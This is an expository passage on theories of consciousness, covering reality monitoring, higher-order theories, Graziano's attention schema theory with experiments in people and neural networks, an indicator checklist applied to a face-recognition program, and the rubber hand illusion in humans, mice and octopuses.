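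The theory therefore proposes a "discriminator", which estimates whether a signal reflects the outside world. It might compare the signal with the usual level of noise, and check whether the signal changes with the person's intentions, as a deliberately imagined face does. It outputs its estimate with a pointer to the signal, of the kind Block describes. If the representation of Aniston's face is at address 101, the output means "101 reflects the world as it is right now". A system that forms beliefs can then look up address 101 and conclude that Aniston is there. A signal becomes conscious when the discriminator sends this system a pointer to that signal.

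This output represents a signal but not a self. Michel describes the result as representing that "you're currently seeing" something, but the "you" comes from his description. The discriminator only receives signals from one brain, so it doesn't have to mark whose they are. On this theory, then, the brain has to represent one of its own states, but not as its own.

The discriminator's verdict can be read as higher-order, meaning "this signal comes from the outside world", or, as a sceptic might prefer, as a claim about Aniston, meaning "Aniston is here". Suppose a man in a café is vividly imagining her, his discriminator wrongly marks the signal as coming from outside, and she happens to be standing in front of him. The verdict is then true on the sceptic's reading but false on the higher-order one. Michel's other example of an output, "101 is internally generated", fits the higher-order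 reading.

Michel cites evidence that such a monitor exists and makes predictable mistakes. When the visual cortex is more excitable just before a picture appears, people more often report something that isn't there. They also become more confident in telling pictures apart, even when they are no more accurate. A monitor calibrated to a constant level of noise would produce both effects, because it would classify extra noise as signal. Blindsight could be the opposite mistake. Damage to the visual cortex reduces both signal and noise, and a monitor still calibrated to the old noise level would reject real signals as too weak. These findings fit the theory, but they are more direct evidence that people misjudge their own signals than that such judgements make seeing conscious.

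### What a confidence of 0.83 represents

Confidence seems to bring a self into face recognition, because people say "I'm fairly sure it's her". But a program can produce a measure of confidence very easily. In the earlier example, a new photograph scored 0.96 against Aniston and 0.80 against Halle Berry. A function called softmax turns such scores into probabilities. It multiplies each score by a scale, here 10, raises the number e to that power, and divides each result by the total:

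P(Aniston) = e^9.6 / (e^9.6 + e^8.0) = 1 / (1 + e^−1.6) ≈ 0.83

The 0.83 represents the odds that the face is Aniston's rather than Berry's, assuming it belongs to one of them, though someone could read it as "I am 83 per cent sure". The figure depends on the scale. With the same photograph, a scale of 1 would give 0.54 and a scale of 20 would give 0.96. A stranger who scored 0.30 against Aniston and 0.14 against Berry would also get 0.83, because softmax depends only on the difference between the scores.

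An engineer could adjust the scale until about 83 per cent of the matches with this score were correct. The score would then be a good guide to the program's reliability, but that wouldn't make it represent the program. A barometer may correctly predict rain 83 per cent of the time without representing anything about barometers.

To count as a higher-order representation, as Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025) describe it in *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, the number would have to carry information about the program's own representations, such as how reliable they are or where they came from. The 0.83 does not, because the program calculates it from the same scores it uses to choose a name and has no separate information about how good those scores are.

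Some programs come closer. In 2019 Yichun Shi and Anil Jain proposed one that gives each number in an embedding a variance, which measures how uncertain that number is. When the program combines several photographs of a person, it gives less weight to the uncertain numbers. Suppose a clear photograph gives 0.6 for one feature with a variance of 0.01, and a blurred photograph gives 0.2 with a variance of 0.04. Dividing 1 by each variance gives weights of 100 and 25, so the combined value is:

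(100 × 0.6 + 25 × 0.2) / 125 = 0.52

This is much closer to the clear photograph's value. The variance could still be first-order if it represents the range of faces that would fit a blurred picture. But the program uses the variance to decide how much to rely on its own embedding, so it is a better candidate for a higher-order representation than the 0.83. If the variance qualifies, a face-recognition program can represent the quality of its own states without misrepresenting them.

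Even so, most higher-order theorists wouldn't call this program conscious. Brown and colleagues say that critics often confuse the theory with a claim about confidence. The theorists connect the prefrontal cortex with conscious perception, and magnetic stimulation of this area also affects how confident people say they are. This is partly why researchers ask about confidence. The effect suggests that confidence and consciousness share a mechanism, but not that they are the same thing. Any monitoring involved in ordinary conscious perception would be mostly automatic and unconscious, unlike a considered answer of "83 per cent".

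On the reality monitoring theory, the verdict must also give a general belief-forming system a strong and stubborn tendency to believe what the signal indicates. Michel imagines a robot with colour sensors, a discriminator and a belief-forming system of this kind. The robot might report that it still felt an urge to believe something red was there, even though it knew there wasn't. He thinks this robot is as good a guess as any at what a conscious machine would be like. A matching program that compares a score of 0.83 with a threshold has no beliefs for the score to influence, so this conflict can't arise in it.

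There is also evidence that awareness can change while recognition stays the same. Lau and Rosenthal describe a masking experiment in which people could tell two shapes apart equally well in two conditions but more often reported consciously seeing which shape it was in one of them. That condition produced more activity in part of the prefrontal cortex. In another experiment, magnetic stimulation of the same region changed people's reports of awareness without making them worse at the task. Perhaps the stimulation changed only what people were willing to report, but the results fit Lau and Rosenthal's view that performance in most perceptual tasks depends mainly on first-order representations. So although they think consciousness requires self-representation, they don't think recognition in general does.

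Their theory is less successful at explaining prosopagnosia. PH couldn't even guess which of two faces was familiar, so his first-order representations were probably damaged as well. If his brain had represented whose face he saw and lacked only the thought that he was recognising someone, he should have been able to guess well, as people with blindsight can.

### Telling a seen face from an imagined one

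The discriminator's task is hard partly because imagining a face seems to use much of the same machinery as seeing one. *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) explains why brains might work this way. Someone who imagines turning a sofa to get it through a door needs to know how objects look as they turn, and the visual system has already learned this. A separate system for imagination would prevent any confusion between real and imagined sofas, but duplicating all this knowledge would be very wasteful. Brain scans suggest that the brain reuses its perceptual system, and single-neuron recordings published in 2026 support this by showing a shared code for seeing and imagining objects in the human temporal lobe.

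People can confuse imagination and perception in either direction. According to *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, the psychologist Cheves Perky asked people to describe objects while she showed them dim pictures of those objects, and they reported the pictures as products of their imagination. Researchers worry more often about people mistaking something imagined for something real. *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* lists intention as one cue that might prevent this, because people usually choose what to imagine. Its title names another cue, the apparent strength of the signal. Several studies, including one from 2025, found that people were more likely to mistake an imagined object for a real one when they imagined it more vividly.

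Neither cue is enough by itself. Some images come to mind uninvited, and people also control what they see by directing their attention. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea therefore suggest that the brain combines several cues flexibly, possibly in the prefrontal circuits that judge whether a signal is noise. Their paper contains no new data, and they call for research into how this works.

Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, tested whether people know when imagination has misled them. On each trial, participants watched flickering visual noise for two seconds, said whether it contained faint slanted stripes, and rated their confidence. While watching, they imagined the same stripes in some blocks, stripes at right angles to these in others, and nothing in the rest. Each person did 12 blocks of 24 trials, and the researchers analysed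 data from 102 people in the first experiment and 111 in a repeat.

In the first experiment, imagining the same stripes made people more likely to say that stripes were present, but no better at telling whether they were. For example, suppose someone normally says "yes" on 70 per cent of trials with stripes and 20 per cent of trials without. If imagining the stripes raises these figures to 79 and 29 per cent, the person detects the stripes more often and also reports them more often when they are absent, but their sensitivity, d′, stays at about 1.4.

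If people had known that imagining was influencing their answers, they should have been less confident when they said "yes" while imagining. Instead, their confidence shifted along with their answers in both experiments, as though the imagined stripes were extra evidence. The researchers conclude that imagining affected what people perceived and not just how they chose to answer. At the end, participants showed some general understanding that imagining had influenced them, but this was unrelated to how much insight their individual confidence ratings showed.

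The result fits Michel's suggestion that the brain reuses the discriminator for confidence, since confidence ratings would then share the discriminator's mistakes. It also shows that a confidence rating may reveal little about the source of a signal. But the experiment used stripes, and a familiar face has far more detail that could distinguish a real face from an imagined one.

A standard matching program doesn't need to tell imagined faces from real ones, because it never imagines faces and its network activity comes from the photograph it receives. A phone may check whether its camera is pointing at a living person or a printed picture, but that check is first-order because both are in the outside world. An animal that imagined or dreamed of its companions would need some way to tell the imagined ones from the real ones, but that need would come from its imagination, not its ability to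 recognise them.

### When the higher-order state is wrong or has no object

Higher-order theories face a problem when the higher-order state is false. Suppose a viewer's visual system represents Lisa Kudrow, but the higher-order state represents the viewer as seeing Jennifer Aniston. If the experience is like seeing Kudrow, the higher-order state seems irrelevant to it, and if it is like seeing Aniston, the visual state seems irrelevant. Philosophers usually illustrate the objection with colours, using a first-order state of red and a higher-order state of blue. Lau and Brown report in *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?* that Rosenthal accepts the second option, so the experience would be like seeing blue.

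If the higher-order state determines what the experience is like, Rosenthal must also accept that the experience would be the same with no first-order state at all. A person could then have an experience as of seeing Aniston while nothing in their visual system represented her. Ned Block argues that this contradicts the transitivity principle, which was supposed to explain how a visual state becomes conscious when we are aware of it. A state that doesn't exist can't become conscious, so the conscious state would have to be the higher-order one, of which the person is usually unaware.

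In a note to *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?*, Lau and Brown explain that Rosenthal uses the higher-order state to account for what an ordinary experience is like and the first-order state to account for what the person can do. A viewer with only the higher-order state would seem to see Aniston but couldn't use any visual information about her face, for instance to match it to a photograph. Brown's own version of higher-order theory answers Block's objection more directly, by accepting that the phenomenally conscious state is the higher-order one. But it gives up the idea that a visual state becomes conscious because we are aware of it, which made the transitivity principle attractive.

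The reality monitoring theory largely avoids the mismatch between Kudrow and Aniston. Its pointer doesn't copy the content of the representation it points to, so it can't refer to a different woman. The discriminator can still mark noise or an imagined face as real, but that is a mistake about where the signal came from.

Lau and Brown also argue that something close to an experience without a first-order state actually occurs. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome have vivid hallucinations, often of faces, that they know aren't real. In rare cases the syndrome follows damage to the primary visual cortex. If conscious seeing depends on feedback to that area, as Block is inclined to think, patients with this damage lack the first-order states they would need.

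Dobromir Rahnev and colleagues showed people faint stripes where they were attending and stronger stripes where they weren't, balanced so that people did equally well in both places. People still claimed to see stripes more often in the unattended place, including when there were none. When they had to judge which way the stripes tilted, they also rated the unattended ones as more visible. A later experiment with brain scans linked low activity in attention areas to higher confidence, but not to better accuracy or higher average activity in early visual areas. The reported experience seemed stronger than the visual signal could explain.

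Lau and Brown call it "outlandish" to reply that these people only think they have such experiences, because the patients can describe their hallucinations lucidly while having them, and the participants' answers and visibility ratings agreed. But the hallucinations don't show that first-order states are entirely missing. Lau and Brown count the face area in the temporal lobe among the regions that carry first-order representations, and it could be active in a patient whose primary visual cortex is damaged. The cases therefore count more against the view that conscious seeing needs feedback to primary visual cortex than against first-order theories in general. Lau and Brown also take seriously the possibility that first-order and higher-order states together determine what an experience is like.

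Higher-order theorists and illusionists both think that how our minds seem to us depends on how our brains represent them, and that these representations can be wrong. They differ most clearly on peripheral vision. Frankish says that people wrongly believe their visual experience is detailed and colourful out to the edges. Lau and Brown think the experience may well be vivid there, even though the visual signal behind it is poor, because representing oneself as having a vivid experience can be enough to have one.

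Higher-order theorists and illusionists also have different mistakes in mind. A higher-order state may misrepresent which face a person is seeing, or represent them as seeing a face they are only imagining. The properties it wrongly attributes are ones that mental states sometimes have, since people do sometimes see Jennifer Aniston. The illusion of phenomenality attributes to mental states a private, felt quality that, according to illusionists, no state has. On higher-order theories, a correct representation gives rise to consciousness just as a false one does, so "I am seeing Jennifer Aniston" can be evidence of consciousness without being an illusion. An illusionist could still use higher-order states to explain how the illusion arises, but would have to add that they represent seeing as having this private, felt quality.

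### A checklist applied to a face-recognition program

No theory of consciousness has won general acceptance, so one approach is to check a system against several at once. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, drew up a list of 14 "indicator properties" to do this. Their working hypothesis was computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. They left out integrated information theory, which is incompatible with this view. Each indicator is necessary for consciousness according to at least one theory, and a system with more of them is more likely to be conscious.

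The indicators are based on how a system works rather than how it behaves, because developers can train AI systems to imitate human behaviour by very different means. Recognising a face therefore isn't an indicator, however well a system does it. The table applies the list of indicators to the standard matching program described earlier.

| Indicator | What the system must have | Does the program have it? |
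|---|---|---|
| RPT-1 (recurrent processing) | Perceptual modules that process information in loops | No. A photograph passes through the network once. |
| RPT-2 | Organised, integrated perceptual representations | Doubtful. The embedding combines many features of a face but doesn't represent a scene. |
| GWT-1 (global workspace) | Several specialised systems that can work in parallel | No. The program works through its steps in order. |
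| GWT-2 | A workspace with limited capacity, and attention that selects what enters it | No. The embedding is short, but nothing competes for a place in it. |
| GWT-3 | Broadcast of the workspace's contents to all modules | No. Only the comparison step receives the embedding. |
| GWT-4 | Attention that depends on the system's current state and lets it consult modules one after another | No. |
| HOT-1 (higher-order) | Perception that is noisy, generates its own content or receives signals from higher levels | No. The same photograph always gives the same embedding. |
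| HOT-2 | Monitoring that separates reliable perceptions from noise | No. The threshold tests how alike two faces are. |
| HOT-3 | A general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions, which tends to follow the monitor | No. |
| HOT-4 | Sparse and smooth coding that produces a "quality space" | Partly. Similar faces get similar embeddings, but the coding isn't usually sparse. |
| AST-1 (attention schema) | A predictive model of the system's own attention that helps to control it | No. |
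| PP-1 (predictive processing) | Perceptual modules that use predictive coding | No. The network doesn't predict its input and correct itself by the errors. |
| AE-1 (agency) | Learning from feedback and choosing outputs to pursue goals | No. Training corrects the network, but the program doesn't pursue goals. |
| AE-2 (embodiment) | A model of how outputs affect later inputs, used in perception or control | No. |

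The partial success on HOT-4 is less impressive than it may sound. Michel explains that, in quality space theory, two colours look similar to a person because they are hard for that person to tell apart. An embedding likewise places faces close together when the program has difficulty telling them apart. But Michel uses the theory to explain why conscious experiences differ from each other, and relies on the discriminator to explain why they are conscious at all. So placing similar faces close together wouldn't make a program conscious without something like HOT-2 and HOT-3.

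Engineers could make a face-recognition program meet more of the indicators. The program that gives each number in its embedding a variance arguably meets part of HOT-2. Adding loops to the network would satisfy RPT-1, which Butlin and colleagues say some existing AI systems clearly meet. The earlier contest between two units wouldn't satisfy it, because it took place after perception, when the program was choosing a name. None of these changes is necessary for matching faces, since the standard program already does that.

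The list has critics, but their objections hardly affect this result. Butlin, Long and their colleagues set out the method more formally in 2025. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), they then argued that it could accommodate theories that don't assume computational functionalism. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* discusses the 2025 proposal and weighs computational functionalism against biological naturalism, on which consciousness depends on features of living things. It questions whether conscious AI is practically possible and whether anyone is in a position to judge that a particular system is conscious. These doubts would be a serious problem if the program had met most of the indicators, but a biological naturalist has no more reason than Butlin and colleagues to think that a phone is conscious.

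An illusionist will notice that the indicators don't include an illusion. A monitor could satisfy HOT-2 even if it classified every signal correctly. Misrepresentation is most likely in AST-1, because a simplified model of attention might leave out so much that it represents attention as something it isn't.

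## Models of one's own attention and body

Most people would say that they both see Jennifer Aniston's face and are aware of seeing it. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks they say this because the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, called an attention schema. In *Illusionism Big and Small*, Graziano (2024) presents this as an illusionist theory, though he would rather call consciousness a caricature than an illusion. "Illusion" suggests that nothing is there, whereas he thinks the model is a partly inaccurate depiction of something real.

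### From attention to a claim of awareness

Attention, in Graziano's sense, is a competition between signals. A viewer's brain represents Aniston's face, the sofa behind her and the hum of the fridge, and these representations compete for strength. The brain processes the winning representation more deeply, so that representation has more influence on what the viewer remembers, says and does. The brain can do all this without representing that it is doing so.

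But a model of the competition would be useful. Engineers have long argued that a controller works better if it contains a model of what it controls. The brain has a model of the body, called the body schema, that tracks where the arm is and how it moves. Attention also shifts and fixes on things, so Graziano proposes that the brain models it for the same reason.

The body schema leaves out most facts about an arm. With their eyes closed, people can tell that an arm is raised and bent at the elbow, but they can't describe its muscles or blood vessels. The attention schema likewise leaves out neurons and the ways they inhibit each other, because that information wouldn't help the brain direct attention. It therefore describes something inside the person that takes hold of things vividly and has no physical parts. Graziano thinks people are describing this when they talk about their conscious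 experience.

In *Consciousness and the attention schema*, Graziano (2020) separates what the brain physically has, what its models represent, what higher cognition concludes from those models, and what the person says. In the example, the brain has a strong signal about Aniston's face. The attention schema represents this as the viewer's mind having hold of the face, the viewer concludes that she is experiencing it, and she says so. Webb and Graziano's *The attention schema theory* (2015) treats attention as one more attribute of the thing seen, so the brain represents an object as red, round, in a certain place, and attended to by me.

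Graziano argues that people can talk about their experience only if the brain contains information that depicts it. Having something in the brain isn't enough to enable a person to report it. Everyone's brain has a complex pattern of blood flow, for instance, but nobody can introspect and describe it, because no model passes that information on to the systems for thought and speech. Being conscious therefore wouldn't by itself explain why people claim to be, and Graziano sees no reason to expect the information behind the claim to be accurate.

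A realist could accept this and say that the information comes from real experience. Graziano answers that neurons would then need some way to detect a feeling, as cells in the retina detect light. This is a serious problem for someone who thinks feelings are separate from brain processes, but less of a problem if a feeling is a brain process, since one brain process can easily affect another. Someone with the second view still has to accept that the brain's description of the feeling may be wrong.

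Graziano argues that the model depicts attention because attention changes along with people's reports of awareness. When someone with closed eyes says that their arm is up, it usually is, which is good evidence that they are relying on a model of the arm. After an amputation the model may persist as a phantom limb, but it was still a model of the arm. Similarly, a driver who says she wasn't conscious of a road sign almost certainly wasn't attending to it. Researchers have separated attention from reported awareness in the laboratory, though with difficulty.

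### Three imagined machines

A few lines of code would be enough to give a program attention and a model of that attention. In *What makes us so certain that we're conscious?*, Graziano says that such a program wouldn't be conscious, and imagines three machines to explain why. Each has a perfect speech engine, which translates whatever information the machine contains into English.

The first machine has a model that records only where its attention is pointing. This may help it control its attention, but when the speech engine reads the model out, the machine just lists locations. The second machine has a much richer model, which depicts its attention as a moray eel darting around the world. Perhaps the machine already had a model of eels and reused it. This machine claims there is an eel outside it and doesn't claim to be conscious.

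The third machine has no attention and therefore no attention schema. But its self-model describes a subtle, powerful, nonphysical essence with all the properties that people attribute to consciousness. When the speech engine reads out this description, the machine claims to be conscious.

The important thing is therefore what the model depicts. The second machine models its attention in detail but under the wrong description, while the third has the right description but nothing for it to describe. Graziano says that having an attention schema doesn't make a system conscious. He is certain that a system will believe it is conscious if its self-model depicts it that way. He has a separate hypothesis that such models evolved because they help to control attention, and he thinks the evidence increasingly supports it.

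The same test gives a different result for a model of a face. If we connected the speech engine to a viewer's face region, it would output "this is Jennifer Aniston", or "this is Lisa Kudrow" if the region had misidentified the face. Neither sentence mentions an inner experience. Graziano makes a similar point about workspace theory. A workspace that contained only information about an apple would let someone say that the apple is red, but not that they have an experience of it. So on his theory the guess about faces is right. But a system's model of itself doesn't necessarily depict consciousness, since the first two machines model their own attention without producing any claim to be conscious.

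*From cacophony to hierarchy* suggests that, on this theory, an AI system might become conscious if it had attention and a descriptive model of that attention. It might then report that it feels like it has a mind focusing on the user's words, and the report would be honest because it would match the system's internal model. Graziano's first machine shows that this depends on how the model describes attention. If the model only listed which words had the most influence, the system would have no reason to mention a mind.

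Graziano requires more for consciousness than a stored sentence, although the third machine seems to set the bar that low. A recording can play the sentence "I contain a nonphysical essence", but nobody thinks that the recording believes it. Graziano describes the self-model as automatic and says that it makes its owner believe in its own consciousness. *The Attention Schema Theory of Consciousness* adds that the machine's computations keep returning to the conclusion that its self-description is literally true. A recording has no computations that could reach a conclusion. The speech engine makes the examples vivid, but it also makes it easy to forget that the machine must be able to form beliefs.

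### A memory warning and a diagram of a clock

The second commenter on the forum was unconvinced that a model of attention is so special, and gave the example of a computer warning that reads "RAM usage is above 90%". RAM is the computer's working memory, so the warning is a very simple model of how much of it the computer is devoting to various tasks. Suppose the warning stays on the screen after usage falls below 90%. It comes back a second after the user closes it, and it returns again when the user restarts the computer, even though usage is now only 38%.

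The warning is a simplified, false description of the computer's own state, and correcting it doesn't make it go away. The commenter compared it to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which one line still looks longer than another after you have measured them and found them equal. If a self-model that persists after correction were enough for consciousness, a computer with this faulty warning would be conscious.

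The commenter's earlier comparison with a diagram of a running cuckoo clock raises the separate question of why so much should depend on adding a model of attention to a brain. The change seems small and seems to need little extra computing power, and the brain was already doing far more complicated things.

Graziano's machines suggest an answer to the first example. The warning depicts a percentage, so a speech engine connected to it would produce statements only about memory. The warning may be wrong about the computer, but it doesn't describe the computer as having an experience. The same answer applies to the related objection that the theory makes every controller with an internal model conscious, including the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. A model of a moving arm doesn't depict consciousness, however useful it is.

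The warning also resists correction in a different way from the Müller-Lyer illusion. Someone who knows that the lines are equal still sees them as unequal. The computer, however, may never compare the measurement of 38 per cent with the faulty warning. Only the user compares them, and the user isn't fooled. But one could build a computer that compared the two and kept relying on the warning. It would have something like a false belief about its memory that persists despite the evidence, though still not one about its experience.

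The diagram lies outside the clock and doesn't affect how it runs, whereas the attention schema is part of the brain and helps control what the brain does. This difference is important, but it doesn't fully answer the commenter. Suppose the clock contained a small model of its own pendulum and used it to keep better time. Few people would think the clock now mattered. An illusionist could again say that the model has the wrong content, but the commenter could then ask why a model with the right content should matter so much.

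Graziano doesn't have to say that it does. He thinks asking which part of the system contains the consciousness is a mistake, like asking which part of a car contains its driving. The attention schema explains why people say they are conscious, but the commenter asked what deserves moral concern. Someone could accept the explanation and still care about the processes the schema describes, or about an animal's efforts to avoid harm.

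The commenter also allowed that the relevant models might have to meet several conditions, and thought that views range from those with many conditions, under which only systems much like animal brains would qualify, to those with very few, under which many more systems would be conscious. Requiring a model to depict an inner awareness and to make the system believe in it excludes the warning and the clock. This requirement doesn't set a sharp boundary, because it doesn't specify how detailed the depiction must be or what counts as believing it.

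### Tests in people

If the brain uses an attention schema to control attention, people should sometimes attend to things without being aware of them, but control that attention less well. Yoshiaki Tsushima and colleagues found a surprising result of this kind in a 2006 experiment, described by Thorat and Chopra (2026) in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*. Participants had to pick out two digits from a rapid stream of letters while irrelevant dots moved in the background. Their performance dropped sharply when 5 per cent of the dots moved together, but when 20 per cent did, it was about as good as with no shared motion.

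The weaker distraction therefore harmed performance more. At 5 per cent, people couldn't reliably tell which way the dots were moving. When the researchers made the dots fainter, people needed more shared motion to see its direction, and the drop in performance also occurred at a higher percentage. Tsushima and colleagues suggested that the brain suppresses a distraction it has clearly registered, while a weaker one interferes without triggering this control.

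In 1997 Peter McCormick told people that a target would usually appear on the opposite side from a brief cue. When they saw the cue, they identified targets faster on the opposite side. When they missed it, they were faster on the cue's own side, which suggests that the cue drew their attention and they couldn't redirect it. But people's brains may also have better information about the location of a cue they see, which could explain the difference without an attention schema.

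Wilterson, Kemper and colleagues (2020), in *Attention control and the attention schema theory of consciousness*, found that a stimulus could draw people's attention automatically without their being aware of it, but they had to be aware of it to use it to direct their attention. They didn't need to be aware of the task's rules in either case. This fits attention schema theory, according to which people who lose awareness of a stimulus should have less control over their attention to it but still be able to attend to it.

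Brain scans are harder to interpret. In 2016, Graziano and colleagues compared brain activity when people were and weren't aware of a stimulus, while trying to keep attention equal. Awareness was associated with activity in networks that overlap the temporoparietal junction, towards the back and side of the brain. Jorge Morales and colleagues objected that the experiment hadn't controlled attention well enough. In *The temporoparietal junction and awareness* (2018), Graziano replied that attention behaves differently with and without awareness, but that researchers can still roughly match its level, and that a remaining imbalance probably doesn't explain the result.

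The ability to judge one's own accuracy, like control of attention, seems to vary with awareness. In 2011 Navindra Persaud and colleagues tested GY, the blindsight patient, with stimuli adjusted so that he was right 76 per cent of the time in his normal field of vision and 79 per cent in his blind field. He reported seeing 43 per cent of the stimuli in the normal field and only 3 per cent in the blind one. When he could bet on his answers, his bets matched his accuracy more closely in the normal field than in the blind one. Thorat and Chopra wonder whether the brain uses parts of the same system to model its attention and to judge its own accuracy, but nobody has established that it does.

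Other processing seems to need no awareness. A 2015 experiment by André Keizer and colleagues provides some evidence that the brain can link visual features without it. People responded more slowly to a striped patch if it shared only its location or only its tilt with an earlier patch, which suggests that the brain had linked the two features. The delay was 8.6 milliseconds when people could see the earlier patch and 5.8 when a mask hid it, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Combining the features of a face is far more complicated, however.

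Thorat and Chopra conclude that the evidence links awareness most clearly to the control of attention. They warn that this link doesn't show that awareness produces the control, since a third process could produce both. A workspace theorist could equally say that people control a distraction better once many systems have information about it. Even firm evidence for an attention schema wouldn't establish the second half of Graziano's theory, that people rely on this model of attention when they say they have experiences. Chalmers and Kammerer object that an incomplete model needn't make experience seem so hard to explain physically, or make that impression so compelling.

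### Tests in artificial networks

Researchers can leave an attention schema out of an artificial network to see what happens, though they can't remove one from a person. In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) tested a program that had to catch a falling ball with a paddle. At every step, random black pixels covered about half of the screen, except inside a small window that stood for the program's attention. The program had to keep this window on the ball. In one version, it had a separate display of where the window was, which served as its attention schema.

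The programs needed the schema to control the window. According to the abstract of *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* (2021), programs that lacked the schema from the start were also worse at learning the task. But the researchers had built the schema in, so the experiment didn't show whether a system would develop one by itself.

In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) gave a similar program an extra square that it could move around a separate display. The square started where the attention window did, but it didn't have to follow the window after that. After training, the program scored 3.74 out of 4 for following the ball and 1.73 out of 2 for catching it. When the researchers made the square move at random, the scores fell to 0.93 and −0.03. Scores could be negative because the program lost points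 for mistakes.

The program had learned to use the square to keep track of its attention. From the square alone, another network could work out the exact position of the window 61 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent when the square moved at random and 1.6 per cent by guessing. The square gave hints rather than copying the window's movements, and the hints worked about as well as an exact copy. The square was most useful with a moderate amount of noise. When the noise turned every pixel outside the window black, the window was easy to find without the square.

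These programs are very close to the first of Graziano's imagined machines. Their schemas contain information about where attention is, but nothing resembling inner awareness. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) notes that the 2021 results don't test anything subjective in the theory. The results support the claim that a model of attention is useful, but don't show whether such a model would ever lead a system to claim to have experiences.

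Graziano also thinks that people use the attention schema to understand each other, since knowing what someone is attending to helps predict what they will do. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of combining attention with an internal model in programs that had to cooperate, for example to avoid ghosts or clean a maze. The version based on Graziano's theory did best, but the researchers called the results preliminary and that version's advantages marginal.

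Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to sort pictures of things such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Some of the networks also learned to predict their own attention, which gave them an "attention schema". The researchers then trained each network to tell another network's real patterns of attention from scrambled ones. The networks were right 80.9 per cent of the time when both had an attention schema and 52.8 per cent, little better than guessing, when neither did.

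Most of the benefit came from giving a schema to the network whose attention was being judged. The judging network was right 70.6 per cent of the time when only the other network had a schema, and 54.6 per cent when only the judging network had one. Learning to predict its own attention seems to have made a network's attention more regular, and so easier for other networks to judge. Pairs of networks with schemas also did better at colouring in a picture together without painting over each other's work.

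Farrell and colleagues found that networks with an attention schema were no better at sorting pictures than networks without one. This is their most relevant result for face recognition, though they hadn't made a prediction about it. The test had little power to detect a small difference, and telling a golf ball from a garbage truck is much easier than identifying a person. Still, the networks without a schema did learn to sort the pictures, and having a schema gave a detectable benefit only when networks had to interpret or work with each other.

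Knowing who someone is differs from knowing what they are attending to. A viewer who sees Aniston glance at a door may represent her as aware of the door, and Graziano thinks people use much the same machinery to represent their own awareness. But a viewer can identify her from a photograph in which her eyes are closed.

### The rubber hand

A judgement about one's own body lies somewhere between a judgement about a face and a judgement about one's own awareness. In 1998 Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen sat people at a table with their left arm hidden behind a screen and a life-sized rubber hand in view. An experimenter stroked both hands with paintbrushes at the same time. After ten minutes, people tended to agree that they felt the touch where they saw the rubber hand, and that the rubber hand felt like their own.

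The researchers also asked people to close their eyes and show where their left hand was by moving their right hand under the table. After the stroking, people judged their left hand to be closer to the rubber hand than they had before, and the error was larger in those who reported the illusion for longer. In 2003 Carrie Armel and V. S. Ramachandran bent one of the rubber fingers back as if to hurt it, and people's skin conductance rose, much as it does when they see a familiar face.

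The shift in position may need nothing more than a weighted average of what people see and feel. Suppose that the real hand is at 0 centimetres and the rubber one is at 15, and that the brain gives the felt position four times as much weight as the seen one:

(4 × 0 + 1 × 15) / 5 = 3

The person would place their hand 3 centimetres too close to the rubber one. A robot that combined a camera with sensors in its joints could make the same mistake, and nobody would need to suppose that it felt anything. The shift can also occur without a strong feeling of ownership. In 2011 Marieke Rohde and colleagues found that people's estimates of their hand's position shifted towards a rubber hand even when nobody stroked it, although people then had a much weaker sense of owning it.

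Suggestion may explain some of what people report. In 2020 Peter Lush and colleagues tested 353 people and found that those who responded more strongly to imaginative suggestions, the kind hypnotists use, also reported a stronger illusion. In a separate study, Lush described the procedure to people who hadn't undergone it, and their guesses about what they would feel matched the usual results. Participants might therefore be producing the experience, or at least the report, that they think the experimenter expects.

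In 2022, Henrik Ehrsson and colleagues reanalysed the data from the 353 people. Researchers usually compare the illusion when the strokes match in time with the illusion when they don't, and Ehrsson's team found that suggestibility didn't predict the difference. Lush's side answered that people also expect a weaker effect when the strokes don't match, so the comparison doesn't remove the influence of expectations. Suggestion probably affects how strongly people say they feel the illusion, but whether it explains the whole effect is much less clear.

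Animals don't know what the experimenter hopes to find. In 2016 Makoto Wada and colleagues stroked mice's tails and a rubber tail, then grasped the rubber one. The mice reacted as if someone had grasped their own tail more often when the strokes had matched than when they hadn't. In 2025 Zineb Hayatou and colleagues reported a similar experiment with an artificial forelimb. When something threatened the false limb, mice looked towards it more if the touches they had felt on their own limb matched those they had seen on the false one.

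Also in 2025, Sumire Kawashima and Yuzuru Ikeda reported the effect in octopuses. They hid one of each octopus's arms, placed a fake arm in view, and stroked both. When they pinched the fake arm, the octopuses reacted defensively, for instance by changing colour or pulling back their arm. The effect disappeared when the strokes didn't match or the fake arm was in the wrong posture. An octopus's nervous system is very different from a mouse's, so if both experience something like the illusion, it probably doesn't depend on a mammal-like brain.

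However, the animals may simply have learned, after many matching strokes, that a touch on the false limb predicts a touch on the real one. An animal might then flinch because it expects a pinch, without representing the false limb as its own. The octopuses' sensitivity to posture counts somewhat against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because animals may learn such connections more easily when the false limb looks right.

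The animal experiments can't separate two judgements found in human reports, one about a hand ("that hand is mine") and one about an experience ("it feels as if that hand were mine"). Botvinick and Cohen's questionnaire asked about the experience. Most participants knew that the hand was rubber, so they wouldn't have agreed that it really was theirs. A mouse that turns when someone grasps a rubber tail may be mistaking the tail for its own, but its behaviour doesn't show that it represents its own experience.

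"This hand is mine" may be more relevant to consciousness than "this face is hers" because it involves the self. An animal that represents a limb as its own must in some way distinguish its body from everything else. The representation also affects what the animal protects, since a pinch to a limb it treats as its own is a threat, whereas identifying a face as Aniston's usually calls for no defence. Someone who cares most about whether things matter to an animal therefore has a reason to find the hand more interesting.

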